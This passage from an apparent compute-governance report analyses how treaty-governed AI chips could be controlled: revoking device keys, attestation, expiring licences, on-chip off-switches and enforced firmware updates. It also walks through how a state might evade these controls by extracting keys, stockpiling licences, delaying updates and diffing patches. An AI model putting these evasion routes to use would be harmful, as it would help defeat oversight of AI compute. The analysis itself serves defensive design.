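The saving is probably unimportant for State B alone. The sender could encrypt the cluster key separately for each of the 99,500 good chips. At around 100 bytes each, the message would be about 10 megabytes, small enough to carry into the data centre on a memory stick. Broadcast encryption becomes attractive when a single message has to reach all the world's chips. For 20 million chips, separate encryption would take about 2 gigabytes, while the tree method could exclude 10,000 of them with at most 640 kilobytes. *The Blob* (2020), a paper on making leaked keys traceable, describes revocation trees as well suited to devices whose keys are hard to replace, and says that more flexible systems can manage without them.

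The method has two weaknesses that matter more than size. In the basic version, anyone who holds the sender's labels can calculate every chip's keys, so the labels become a master secret. *JEDI* (2019), an encryption system for networks of small devices, uses a public-key version in which anyone can encrypt to a group without holding the group's secret key. This leaves fewer places where a thief could steal secrets, but someone still has to generate the devices' keys.

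The other weakness is that all the chips receive the same cluster key. If State A has found 500 compromised chips and missed one, State B can use the missed chip to read the new key and pass it to the other 500. Pay-television companies have the same problem and respond by tracing, which means sending slightly different versions of a programme to different groups of customers, seeing which version appears in the pirated copy, and narrowing the groups until one customer's key is left. Halving the suspects each time would take 17 rounds for 131,072 keys. Tracing depends on seeing the pirated copy, though, and State A would have no way to see what a secret cluster does with its key.

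A shared cluster key is therefore best used to supplement the separate lookups in Petrie and Aarne's protocol, where each chip must appear under its own identity.

### How Nvidia checks its GPUs

Nvidia already runs a revocation service for individual GPUs. It launched the service in July 2023 with certificates for the H100 and added the switches that link its GPUs in August 2024, according to Nvidia's *Releases* page. Each GPU has a device certificate that uniquely identifies it, so revoking one GPU's certificate does not affect other GPUs.

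NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* divides attestation among several components. Software on the customer's machine collects signed measurements from the GPU. A service supplies the "golden" measurements, NVIDIA's signed record of what genuine firmware and drivers should look like. A verifier, either NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service in the cloud or a program on the customer's own machine, compares the two sets of measurements. A status server reports whether any of the certificates involved is no longer valid.

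Two certificate chains need to be checked, and they correspond to different kinds of failure. The GPU's chain has five certificates, from the device up to Nvidia's root. If one is revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The other chain belongs to the golden measurements for a version of the driver or firmware. If Nvidia revokes that chain, the user must switch versions but can keep the GPU. State A would want both, the first for a single-chip break and the second for a flaw in one firmware version.

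According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the service reports each certificate chain's expiry date, its status (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), the reason for any revocation, and whether the status server's answer contained the verifier's random number, which would show that the answer was fresh. One possible reason for revocation is a "hold", which in ordinary certificate practice is temporary. A hold suits a chip that has failed an inspection but may turn out not to be compromised. It produces a warning, and State A would have to decide in advance how to respond.

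The cloud service returns an error and an empty result when it cannot reach the status server or when the server does not recognise a certificate. This is safer than DigiNotar's practice of answering "good" for unknown certificates.

Revocation does not take effect everywhere immediately. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives a status of "good" that is valid for 24 hours. The sample request also leaves out the random number, so anyone who had saved the response could present it again until it expired. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* page describes an option to store responses for a period the customer chooses, which would lengthen the delay.

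Attestation is harder in isolated data centres, because even a customer who runs the verifier locally needs Nvidia's servers for the golden measurements and the certificate status (NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*). Intel's attestation service, which can check Nvidia GPUs, also needs those servers, according to Intel's documentation. For sites without a connection, Nvidia offers a product called Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the premises (NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*). If Trust Outpost ran in State B's data centre, State B would decide how old the stored data could get, so State A should run its own verifier outside and send in only the random challenges.

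This machinery would suit State A quite well, except that Nvidia decides which keys to revoke. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the cloud service also discloses that customers who use it give the company their network addresses and the identities of their GPUs. More importantly, the checks establish only that Nvidia has not revoked a key, so they cannot reveal whether State B has recently copied it.

### Disc players, display cables and phones

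Three consumer technologies have relied on revoking device keys to counter owners who wanted to defeat their protections. They provide the longest available record of revocation against a device's own user, although none faced a state adversary and all used much weaker hardware than a sealed enclosure.

#### AACS

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and the defunct HD DVD format. It uses the method of Naor and colleagues. Each disc carries a block of encrypted keys that every licensed player can read, except players the administrators had revoked before the factory pressed the disc.

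On 11 February 2007 a member of the Doom9 internet forum published a key that could unlock every disc released up to then. The administrators of the discs' copy-protection system announced on 16 April that they had revoked the keys of the affected software players, whose users had to install an update to play new films. The first discs with the new key block went on sale on 22 May, 100 days after the leak, but a company called SlySoft had been selling a program that could copy them since at least 17 May. The replacement key appeared on a public blog on 23 May.

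The revocation worked as designed but gave no protection in this round, mainly because the new keys went into the same sort of software on the same sort of home computer, where people could find them in memory. Old discs also stayed permanently readable with the old key. Likewise, weights sent to a chip before its revocation would stay readable with the chip's old key.

#### HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. In the original version, each device has a 40-bit public identity, in which exactly 20 bits are ones, and 40 secret numbers. The licensing body calculated the secret numbers by adding together the rows of a secret 40-by-40 table that matched the positions of the ones in the device's identity.

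Because this is only addition, an attacker can solve for the whole table using the secret numbers of about 40 suitable devices. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published that attack in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the table online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine.

The designers had provided for revocation by letting new films carry lists of banned identities. The leak made those lists useless, because anyone with the table, about 11 kilobytes of data, could calculate valid secret numbers for any of roughly 138 billion possible identities and switch to a new one whenever the old one was banned. The only remedy was to move to a different system. HDCP's second version, which uses ordinary public-key certificates, had come out in 2008, but devices built for the first version could not be converted.

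Governed chips could suffer a similar loss if somebody stole the manufacturer's key for signing device certificates. State B could then certify as many imaginary chips as it liked. State A could still reject them, because their public keys would not be among the 100,000 on its register of good chips. HDCP had no such register, since a television has to work with any player a customer brings home. The register would not help if the thief could also calculate the real chips' private keys, which is why it is dangerous to derive them all from one central secret.

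#### Android

Android phones can attest that an app's keys are in secure hardware, and banks and other companies use this to detect phones that their owners have modified. Phone makers originally installed the attestation keys at the factory. To protect privacy, Google's compatibility rules required them to share each key among many phones, with 100,000 phones of one model as the benchmark.

Google publishes a list of revoked attestation keys. In *Aegon*, a proposal to have phones sign receipts for licensed content, Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026) explain that once a phone's key is listed, its new attestations fail, but those already checked remain valid. They suggest that an affected phone generate new keys and register again. That would not be enough for a phone with a shared factory key, because the revoked key would have to certify the new ones.

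Factory keys have leaked repeatedly. By 2025, owners of modified phones were sharing them online and loading them into a program called TrickyStore, which signs attestations with the leaked key instead of the phone's own. When Google revoked a key, these users looked for another. No reliable public count of the leaks exists, but each leaked key may also belong to tens of thousands of phones whose owners have done nothing wrong.

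Google's long-term response has been to change how phones get their keys. Phones that launched with Android 13 or later must support remote provisioning, in which each phone uses its own secret to obtain short-lived certificates from Google's servers. Google can then refuse a compromised phone its next certificate without affecting other phones. In May 2025 Google also tightened Play Integrity, the service most apps use for these checks. On Android 13 and later, its highest rating now requires a security update from the past year. In February 2026 Google began moving remotely provisioned phones to a new root certificate, while phones with factory keys stay on the old one. A strict verifier could eventually stop accepting the old root, but it would then reject many older phones that still work.

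### When keys leak faster than anyone finds them

In each of these cases, the speed of revocation mattered less than the supply of new keys. The same applies to State B. If it extracts keys at a steady rate, the number of compromised chips that State A still trusts is roughly that rate multiplied by the time State A takes to discover each compromise. At 10 chips a week and 20 weeks to discovery, that number settles at about 200. State A can tolerate this if the agreement is about frontier training, but not if one chip is enough to steal a secret.

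A cheap, repeatable attack as quick as TEE.fail could compromise all 100,000 chips within weeks, probably before State A had finished investigating the first. State A could then withdraw trust from the whole chip model, but it would lose its view of the uncompromised chips as well as the compromised ones and would have to rely on power meters, network taps and inspectors.

Revocation therefore works well against occasional single-chip breaks, provided that each chip has its own key and State A can find out about the break. Faster revocation would have done little for AACS or HDCP. It helps more to make the next key harder to get, for example with better enclosures and keys that no central secret can reproduce.

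## Disabling chips by letting their licences lapse

Removing 500 chips from State A's list does not stop them running. Turning them off is harder, because State B can block a command to stop just as it can withhold a revocation. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The chip runs only while new licences keep arriving, so State B cannot keep it running by blocking messages.

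Cutting the electricity would also disable the chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats the complete shutdown of a monitored building as the last resort. But somebody on site has to control the power supply, and State B could expel them. Expiring licences need nobody on site. This method is usually called offline licensing because a chip can check a licence without a network connection.

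### How a licence works

Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches describes the following exchange:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance, the amount of work it may still do, is zero.
2. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and outputs it.
3. State B forwards the nonce to the regulator.
4. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that nonce, and State B loads the licence onto the chip.
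5. The chip checks the regulator's signature and checks that the licence matches its nonce.
6. If both are right, the chip raises its allowance by a set amount.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until another valid licence arrives.

State B can safely carry all these messages itself, because it cannot alter a licence or reuse an old one. A nonce has 128 bits, so even after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. For licences, as for secure boot, the chip stores only a public key, so an attack like TEE.fail would make the chip's attestations untrustworthy but would not produce a valid licence for it.

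O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into the licence, a meter for use, and throttling when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or hours. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours arithmetic operations, because a regulator could then cap the size of a training run as well as pause it.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence lapses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its normal performance. This would do less harm to an honest owner whose licence was late, but 100,000 chips at 1% add up to 1,000 chips at full speed. If State B could combine the throttled chips efficiently, which would be difficult, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 115 days.

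A regulator can also attach conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips might have to report their activity or location before renewal. A licence could require a minimum firmware version too.

### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding licences to existing chips through an update. Each licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip and a serial number. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

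The chip needs three security features. Firmware verification and rollback protection prevent State B from running firmware that lacks the licence check. Secure memory, which keeps its contents without power and resists outside changes, stores the chip's ID and the serial number of the last licence used. The chip rejects any licence with a lower or equal number, so State B can't reuse a licence, and the ID prevents State B from using one licence on thousands of chips.

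Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 has all three, but doesn't specify how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses, each of which it can burn once to record a used licence. If a chip had 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A chip without enough memory could instead include a nonce in each licence request.

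The paper estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year for deployment. It considered the task probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021. But in March 2021 Nvidia accidentally removed the limit from one model when it released a test driver. Petrie notes that a single faulty release can defeat licensing indefinitely on any chip that still accepts that version.

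State B would also have to install the update, which it does not want to do. The paper suggests making installation a condition of buying more chips or of keeping the warranty, with an attestation that the chip can no longer run the old firmware.

More than two and a half years later, no chipmaker has announced such an update. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator accused the company of building in kill switches and tracking. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that any such control is a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit.

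That objection is strongest against a secret switch with one key and weaker against a published design that needs several signatures. Even with the published design, a stolen key or a failed licence server could still do great damage. In either case, the objection makes voluntary adoption by the leading manufacturer look unlikely.

Nvidia has been more willing to support location checks. On 1 December 2026 it said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

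Licensing remains a popular proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found firmware-based licensing in three and kill switches in four. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a voting system in which the people affected by an AI agent decide whether to renew its signed compute licence. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

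### Ten thousand checks on one chip

If State B defeats the one component that enforces a firmware check, it can use the whole chip without a licence. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own nonce, allowance and signature checker, and controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing a data packet. When a block's allowance runs out, its operation stops working and the chip's results become useless.

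The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Suppose State B tries to disable the blocks with a focused ion beam. If each edit took one minute, 10,000 edits would take almost seven days per chip, and a hundred machines running day and night would need nearly a year to free 5,000 chips. The edits would also have to be very reliable, because the security circuits sit next to the logic they control. If each edit had a 99.99% chance of leaving that logic intact, only 37% of the chips would survive all 10,000. At 99.9%, about one chip in 22,000 would survive. Petrie adds that the smallest features on current AI chips are finer than the most common ion beams can resolve.

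These figures apply only if State B has to attack the blocks one by one. If all 10,000 share a design and a badly timed signal can raise the allowance without a licence, the same attack works on every block of every chip, and a class break is no harder than it would be with a single block. The break may also be permanent, since a firmware update can't rewrite the circuits.

Petrie proposes mixing several independently designed types of block on each chip, so that State B would have to find a separate flaw in each type. Some could use different signature schemes, in case a quantum computer breaks one. Others could work without cryptography. In one version, the regulator and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include the 50 that the nonce selects. After a hundred licences, State B would have seen at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That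 would take up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one per second. But these blocks put secrets back on the chip, where State B can try to read them.

Each extra block is also another part that could fail and disable an honest owner's chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure, or about 1,000 of State B's chips. Designers could reduce that loss with spare circuits, as they do elsewhere on a chip.

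| | 2024 firmware design | 2025 embedded design |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it suits | Existing chips with the three security features | Future chips only |
| Defence against reuse | Serial numbers in secure memory | A new nonce for each licence |
| After a power cut | The current allowance is lost; stored licences still work | The chip needs a new licence |
| Replacing the regulator's key | Possible with a firmware update | Impossible; the key is part of the circuit |
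| Main weakness | One check to defeat | A flaw shared by many blocks |

The embedded design looks much stronger against single-chip breaks, but nobody has reported building it in silicon. The paper gives only circuit sizes and a list of attacks. Fitting thousands of blocks into a processor without slowing it down could be harder than their small area suggests. If each block had its own nonce, the regulator would also have to produce a billion signatures at every renewal for State B's 100,000 chips, unless the design let one signature cover many blocks.

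*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours a single guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure for international agreements. One processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks spread over a chip's surface, but it is also a single point of failure. Petrie lists enclosures as a possible addition to the embedded design, so a cautious designer could use both embedded blocks and an enclosure.

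### How long a licence should last

A chip can't distinguish a regulator who refuses to sign from one whose server is down, so any allowance that keeps an honest owner's chips running through an outage also keeps a dishonest owner's chips running after a refusal. Suppose State B tops up every chip to seven days' allowance each morning. If the regulator's server failed, the chips could keep running for most of a week. They could run just as long if the regulator stopped signing because State B had broken the agreement.

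Very short licences make outages expensive. An outage that idles 100,000 chips wastes about $2 million a day in hardware alone, if each chip costs $30,000 and has a useful life of four years. State B might also suspect that the regulator had staged the outage to put pressure on it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

Short licences are most useful against theft. Under the firmware design, a thief who takes a chip also gets any unused licences stored with it, so it matters whether they cover a day or three months. The embedded design is stricter because unplugging a chip sets its allowance to zero and invalidates the licence for the old nonce. Licence length then matters mainly when somebody seizes a whole data centre with the power on, or when the owner is breaking the rules.

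#### Sites without a network connection

Some military and industrial systems have no outside connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes renewing their licences by physical delivery. Under the firmware design, the courier only has to bring files in, because the regulator needs nothing more from the chips once it has a list of their IDs.

The embedded design also requires data to come out. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips would produce 16 gigabytes of random numbers per renewal. State B's guards could not check these numbers for stolen secrets, because well-encrypted data also looks random. If somebody had corrupted the chips' design, 42 renewals would in principle be enough to smuggle out a 671-gigabyte model. Petrie acknowledges this concern, which would give State B a strong reason to insist on fewer renewals.

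A power failure would be worse, because every chip at the site would restart with no allowance and a new nonce, and would stand idle until the courier had been to the regulator and back. Petrie's alternative block, which counts its licences instead of choosing random numbers, could help. The regulator would know the next few numbers in advance and could sign some spare licences for emergencies, although State B could hoard them.

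Longer licences for isolated sites seem reasonable, but State B should not be free to decide which sites count as isolated. If it were, it would have a good reason to disconnect all of them.

#### Work that never needs a licence

Petrie and colleagues suggest another way to make outages less harmful. When a licence expires, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always permits certain work, such as computation in very small clusters or running a particular approved model with its safeguards. Hospitals or banks that used only approved models would hardly notice an outage, and the regulator would have less power over them. However, nobody can force an owner to update the baseline. A loophole in it would stay open, and a model that seemed safe when it was approved might later turn out to be dangerous.

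### Saving up allowance

Petrie's firmware design meters use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Chips also tend to have several internal clocks, so a chip could compare them to detect tampering and discard its remaining allowance if they didn't match.

Unused allowance accumulates on an idle chip. Suppose the regulator grants every chip a week's worth of cycles each week, and State B leaves 50,000 chips idle for six months. It would then have about 9.1 million chip-days, enough for a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, which it could start on the day it left the agreement. Under the embedded design, State B would have to keep the idle chips switched on, because cutting the power erases the allowance. This uses electricity but is otherwise easy.

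Petrie suggests that the regulator issue a chip more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. This works only while the device key is secret.

It would be safer if each chip could store no more than, say, seven days' allowance. The regulator would also have to limit the number of unused licences in circulation, since State B could otherwise stockpile them and load them one at a time. An expiry date would be better still, but it needs a protected clock. A guarantee processor in an enclosure could have one. Ten thousand tiny blocks probably could not each have their own, and if they shared a clock, State B could attack it instead of the blocks.

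### If the regulator loses its key

Anyone who steals the key can license any chip that accepts it. If the regulator loses its only copy of the key, it can't issue new licences, and chips stop as their allowances run out, whether or not their owners are honest.

In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the chip manufacturer can recover from the loss by signing an update that contains a new key. A halted chip can still start up and load the update. In the embedded design, the loss would be permanent because the key is built into the circuits. The remedy proposed earlier for stolen keys was a root key that certifies licence-signing keys for short periods. This would be difficult to add because a block without a clock can't tell when a certificate has expired.

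Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would also limit the damage from a lost key, though the regulator would have more keys to guard. If each of ten keys had a 1% chance of permanent loss, the regulator would have a 9.6% chance of losing at least one, compared with 1% with a single key. But each loss would stop 10,000 of State B's chips instead of all 100,000. Although the average number of chips lost is the same in both cases, batches are still worthwhile because an agreement could survive losing a tenth of the chips.

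### Destroying a chip that someone opens

A lapsed licence leaves the chip intact, and a new licence restarts it. The tamper-responsive enclosure of a flexHEG, however, can disable a chip permanently when its sensors detect tampering. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the sensors and the response mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that no outside message can trigger them. If they could be triggered remotely, one stolen key might be enough to destroy 100,000 chips worth $3 billion.

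O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to disable the chip. The enclosure could erase the key that the chip needs to start, delete calibration settings or blow fuses. More drastically, a capacitor could ignite a thin layer of reactive metal particles on the chip, or the enclosure could release acid onto the silicon. The last two methods seem better against State B, whose laboratory might be able to repair a chip that had lost only its settings.

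Destroying chips is a poor substitute for letting their licences lapse when an owner breaks the rules without touching the hardware, because nothing triggers the sensors. False alarms would also destroy about $3 million worth of State B's chips every year at the rate considered earlier, one per chip in a thousand years, whereas a regulator can correct a wrongly refused licence by signing a new one.

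The licence and the enclosure work best together. A lapsed licence disables chips that State B has not tampered with, and the enclosure is meant to destroy a chip before State B can bypass the licence check. A software flaw in the check could defeat both, since State B could exploit it without opening the enclosure.

### Chips that no longer check

A lapse stops only the chips whose licence check still works. Older chips that never had the check keep running, as do chips that State B has altered to run without it. The regulator may not know how many chips State B has altered, because it can keep requesting licences that those chips no longer need.

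If State B has secretly altered 5,000 of its chips, it still loses 95% of its computing power when the licences lapse. That would severely set back frontier training, but the altered chips could still serve a finished model to a great many users.

The lapse does make the altered chips easier to notice. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so a data centre that stays hot after its licences have run out probably contains chips that can run without them. State B could respond by moving those chips to a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, so a site with 5,000 might escape notice.

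## Requiring firmware updates by a deadline

A lapsed licence stops a chip but doesn't fix its flaws. If version 10 of the firmware has a bug that lets State B skip the licence check, every chip running that version has the bug until it loads newer firmware. Only an update can fix a chip without replacing it, but State B has to install the update and may want to keep the bug.

### From a bug report to a refused version

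Suppose an outside researcher reports such a bug on 1 March. An emergency update would then go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers reproduce the attack on a test chip and find out which versions it affects.
2. They write version 11, and other engineers review it.
3. The approvers check version 11 and sign its hash.
4. State B receives the signed file, by courier where a site has no outside connection.
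5. State B installs it on a small group of chips and, if those keep working, on the rest. Each chip checks the signatures and raises its stored version number.
6. Each chip signs an attestation that it runs version 11, including a random number from State A.
7. At the deadline, State A stops accepting attestations from version 10, and chips that still run it stop working.

The first three steps may well take the longest. After Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on AMD's processors, AMD asked them to keep it secret for 126 days, even though it did not need four other governments to sign its response.

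How the approvers check the patch depends on whether they can read its source code. The guarantee processor's code would be open source, so each approver could compile version 11 itself and compare the hash with the one it has to sign. The AI chip's firmware is usually a trade secret, so the approvers could instead use the two kinds of certificate that Imamura proposes, one for the security tests and one for the build. If both certificates carry the same source hash, and the build certificate matches the finished firmware, then the firmware State B will install was built from the tested code.

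The manufacturer could still run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the approvers would have to choose the tests in advance. The prototype runs only one security scanner, on Python code, which is far from checking a GPU's firmware.

For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A site could receive updates and licences every day without any risk of leaking secrets through the same cable. But the attestations in step 6 have to leave the site, so a diode alone would be enough to enforce an update but not to show State A that it had happened.

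### Two ways to enforce the deadline

The flexHEG reports describe firmware that expires and licences that name a minimum version.

In the first method, each update sets its own lifetime, which a clock inside the chip tracks. If the chip has not loaded newer firmware when the time runs out, it locks down. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example. They suggest about one month for the first versions, which are likely to contain bugs, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten the lifetime again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. If they could not agree on new firmware, some fraction of them could extend the lifetime of the old firmware.

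The approvers choose an expiry date before anyone knows about the next bug. If version 10 has a three-month lifetime and someone reports a bug a week after its release, chips can keep running it for almost 12 more weeks, even if the patch is ready the next day. If patches become available at random times in the cycle, the old version remains usable for about six and a half weeks on average after a patch is ready.

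Licences allow a faster response. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. The guarantee processor blocks the chip if the chip has run too long without a licence or if its firmware is older than the specified version. The regulator can therefore wait until a new version exists and require it from the next renewal. Owners can ignore the update only until their next renewal, which is up to three months away with three-month licences and up to a week away with weekly ones.

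State B could stretch that week by using licences it had saved up. It would help if each chip permanently stored the highest minimum firmware version it had received and refused to run anything older, whatever a saved licence allowed. But State B could still withhold new licences from the chip until the saved ones ran out, so the limit on stockpiling matters here too.

Both methods stop chips, unlike voluntary updating, in which State B installs updates when it likes and its chips attest to the version they run. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient if the hardware only has to provide evidence, because each attestation shows which rules it refers to. Voluntary updating is insufficient if the hardware has to guarantee that State B follows the new rules.

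| | Voluntary updates with attestation | Expiring firmware | Licences with a minimum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the deadline | State A, at any time | The approvers, when they sign the old version | The regulator, at each renewal |
| A chip that misses the deadline | Keeps running without State A's trust | Stops | Stops |
| What the chip needs | A device key that nobody has copied | A protected clock | A licence check and a protected clock or cycle counter |
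| Longest delay for an urgent patch | None fixed | The rest of the old version's life | The current licence and any saved ones |

The two enforced methods seem to work best together. Licences would handle emergencies, and the expiry date would still apply if somebody stole the regulator's key and signed licences that allowed old firmware. With either method, a chip that has locked down must still be able to load an update. Otherwise, a server under repair on the deadline would become permanently unusable.

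#### Chips that already run State B's code

If State B has already used the bug to take control of a chip, version 10 will not enforce the deadline. The chip's permanent start-up code could still require version 11, but that code runs only when the chip restarts, and State B can avoid restarting it.

In 2019, Xu, Huber and colleagues built a possible remedy for small internet-connected devices. A separate hardware timer restarts the device unless it regularly receives a freshly signed message. After each restart, protected code checks for required updates before any other software runs. A similar timer on a governed chip would enforce the deadline without relying on the firmware that needs replacing. State B would also have to defeat the timer or the start-up code, which would probably require a physical attack.

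### Going back to old firmware

State B might install version 11, attest to it, and then quietly reload version 10. Rollback protection prevents this only if the chip has raised its stored version number to 11. If the stored number is still 8, the chip can return to version 10. Petrie's 2024 licensing paper therefore recommends that the chip attest to both the stored number and the version it is running.

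Chips in storage are a related problem. Suppose version 9 had a serious bug that version 10 fixed. A chip that State B stored with version 8 accepts any signed version above 8, so State B can load version 9 years later and exploit the bug. If version 9 has an expiry date, it should no longer run by then, unless the bug also lets State B bypass the date check. Inspectors should therefore treat stored chips with old firmware as possible preparation for a violation, even if nobody has touched them.

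### Installing last

Rollback protection also gives states a reason to delay an update that contains a new rule. Suppose the agreement covers State A's chips too, and both states agree to a lower limit on training. Once State A updates, it can no longer train above the limit or reinstall the old firmware. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could wait to update until the others had finished, leaving it the only one still able to break the new rule.

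With a three-month deadline, the advantage could be large. State B's 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days in 90 days, as much as the hypothetical frontier training run considered earlier. State B could finish the run and still meet the deadline by installing the update on the last permitted day.

The approvers could remove most of this advantage by separating the installation date from the date the rule takes effect. Version 11 might contain the new limit but apply it only from 1 June, the day version 10 expires. State A would then lose nothing by installing early. This requires accurate clocks in all the chips, and it works only for new rules. A security patch has to take effect as soon as a chip installs it, because the bug is dangerous from the start.

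### Patches that reveal the bug or break the chip

An attacker can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. State B can compare version 11 with version 10 to find the code that changed and work out what was wrong with the original. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed that a program could do this for several Microsoft patches and produce working attacks, usually within minutes. Even a vague notice can help, as AMD's 2021 bulletin helped Shen and Qin.

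State B would also see the patch earlier than most attackers do, because it is one of the approvers. If reviews take three weeks and installation another two, State B has both versions for five weeks while all its chips still run the vulnerable one. An attack that needs only software could probably take over the whole fleet in a day.

Hiding the patch by encrypting it would require State B to sign firmware that it could not read, which defeats the purpose of an open design. Encryption also adds code that may have its own bugs. AMD encrypts some of its firmware, and Shen and Qin began their attack by exploiting a flaw in how the processor decrypts it. The approvers could shorten the reviews, but the better protection is a chip that can use a forced restart and the keys described below to recover after State B has used the bug.

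Short reviews also make faulty patches more likely. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though it withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Installing a patch on 1,000 of State B's chips two days before the rest would expose most errors of that kind while 99% of the fleet kept working.

Rollback protection makes a faulty patch harder to undo. Once a chip has raised its stored number to 11, it can't return to version 10 and has to wait for the approvers to sign version 12. A chip could avoid this by keeping both versions for a few days and raising the number only after version 11 had run without trouble. State B could still exploit the old bug during those days, but that is probably better than risking the loss of the fleet.

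Intel has had problems with both the updates and the update requirements for servers that use its confidential-computing features. In 2022 it planned to enforce a set of updates from 19 July, but the updates caused functional problems on some products, so Intel postponed enforcement, aiming for no later than 18 April 2023. In 2025 the patches worked, but the list of requirements was wrong. According to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, the company's verification data required a BIOS update for machines that should have needed only a simpler update. A similar mistake in a licence that sets a minimum firmware version would stop legitimate chips from working.

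### Keys that change with the firmware

If State B has copied a chip's device key, and the same key also signs reports for version 11, updating the chip does not restore trust in it. AMD's early confidential-computing processors had this weakness. Each had one permanent signing key, and the firmware version was only a field in the signed report. An attacker could load old firmware with a known bug, extract the key and sign reports claiming any version.

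The remedy is to derive the signing key from the firmware version. Intel already did this for SGX when researchers tested an attack based on the Spectre processor flaw. *SgxPectre Attacks*, a 2018 paper, explains that Intel's microcode updates raise a security version number used to derive the attestation keys. Keys from before the update therefore lose their value, and Intel's attestation service reports a processor without the update as out of date.

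AMD's later design derives the keys from a secret root seed with the chain of hashes described earlier. On a governed chip, the process would go like this:

1. The permanent start-up code checks the new firmware's signatures and reads its version number.
2. It hashes the root seed until it reaches the value for that version.
3. It passes on only that value, locks the seed and erases the values for newer versions.
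4. The chip derives its version 11 key and uses it to sign State A's random number.
5. State A checks the signature against the certificate for that chip and that version.

Someone with only the version 10 key cannot produce a version 11 signature. Even if State B had copied the version 10 keys of all 100,000 chips, valid version 11 signatures would still show that the real chips had loaded the new firmware. Unlike a revocation list, this method works even if State A does not know which keys State B copied. State A can distrust every version 10 key, then trust each chip again once it produces a valid version 11 signature.

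AMD's chain covers three layers of code that the company can update: a bootloader, the security firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each has a version number from 0 to 255, and a new version of any of them changes the final key. The start-up code beneath them is permanent.

#### When a new key proves nothing

The method assumes that State B cannot get the root seed. That assumption has failed on AMD's processors, against both the physical attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) and Shen and Qin's software.

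Shen and Qin succeeded because AMD had protected the chip's security fuses against reading but not properly against writing. This gave them two ways to obtain the seed. They could burn their own public key into the fuses, so that the chip accepted malicious firmware with a high version number, or they could use a side channel to recover the seed one bit at a time. Both methods began with running code on an outdated firmware version.

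Old firmware can therefore compromise new keys. Before relying on version-bound keys, State A would want evidence that no signed version, however old, can reach the seed. It would also need to be sure that version 11 has no similar bug, since an attacker who controls version 11 can use its key. A valid signature shows only the chip's present state, so a chip that ran forbidden work for a month can install the update and still produce an accurate attestation.

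### Flaws that no firmware can repair

Firmware updates cannot change a chip's permanent start-up code or its circuits. If the start-up code accepts false signatures, State B can load any firmware and report any version number. An update can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit, but not always, as the memory-encryption flaw behind TEE.fail shows.

Theft of the update-signing keys can be just as serious, because a thief with enough of them could sign an update that replaces the list of approvers.

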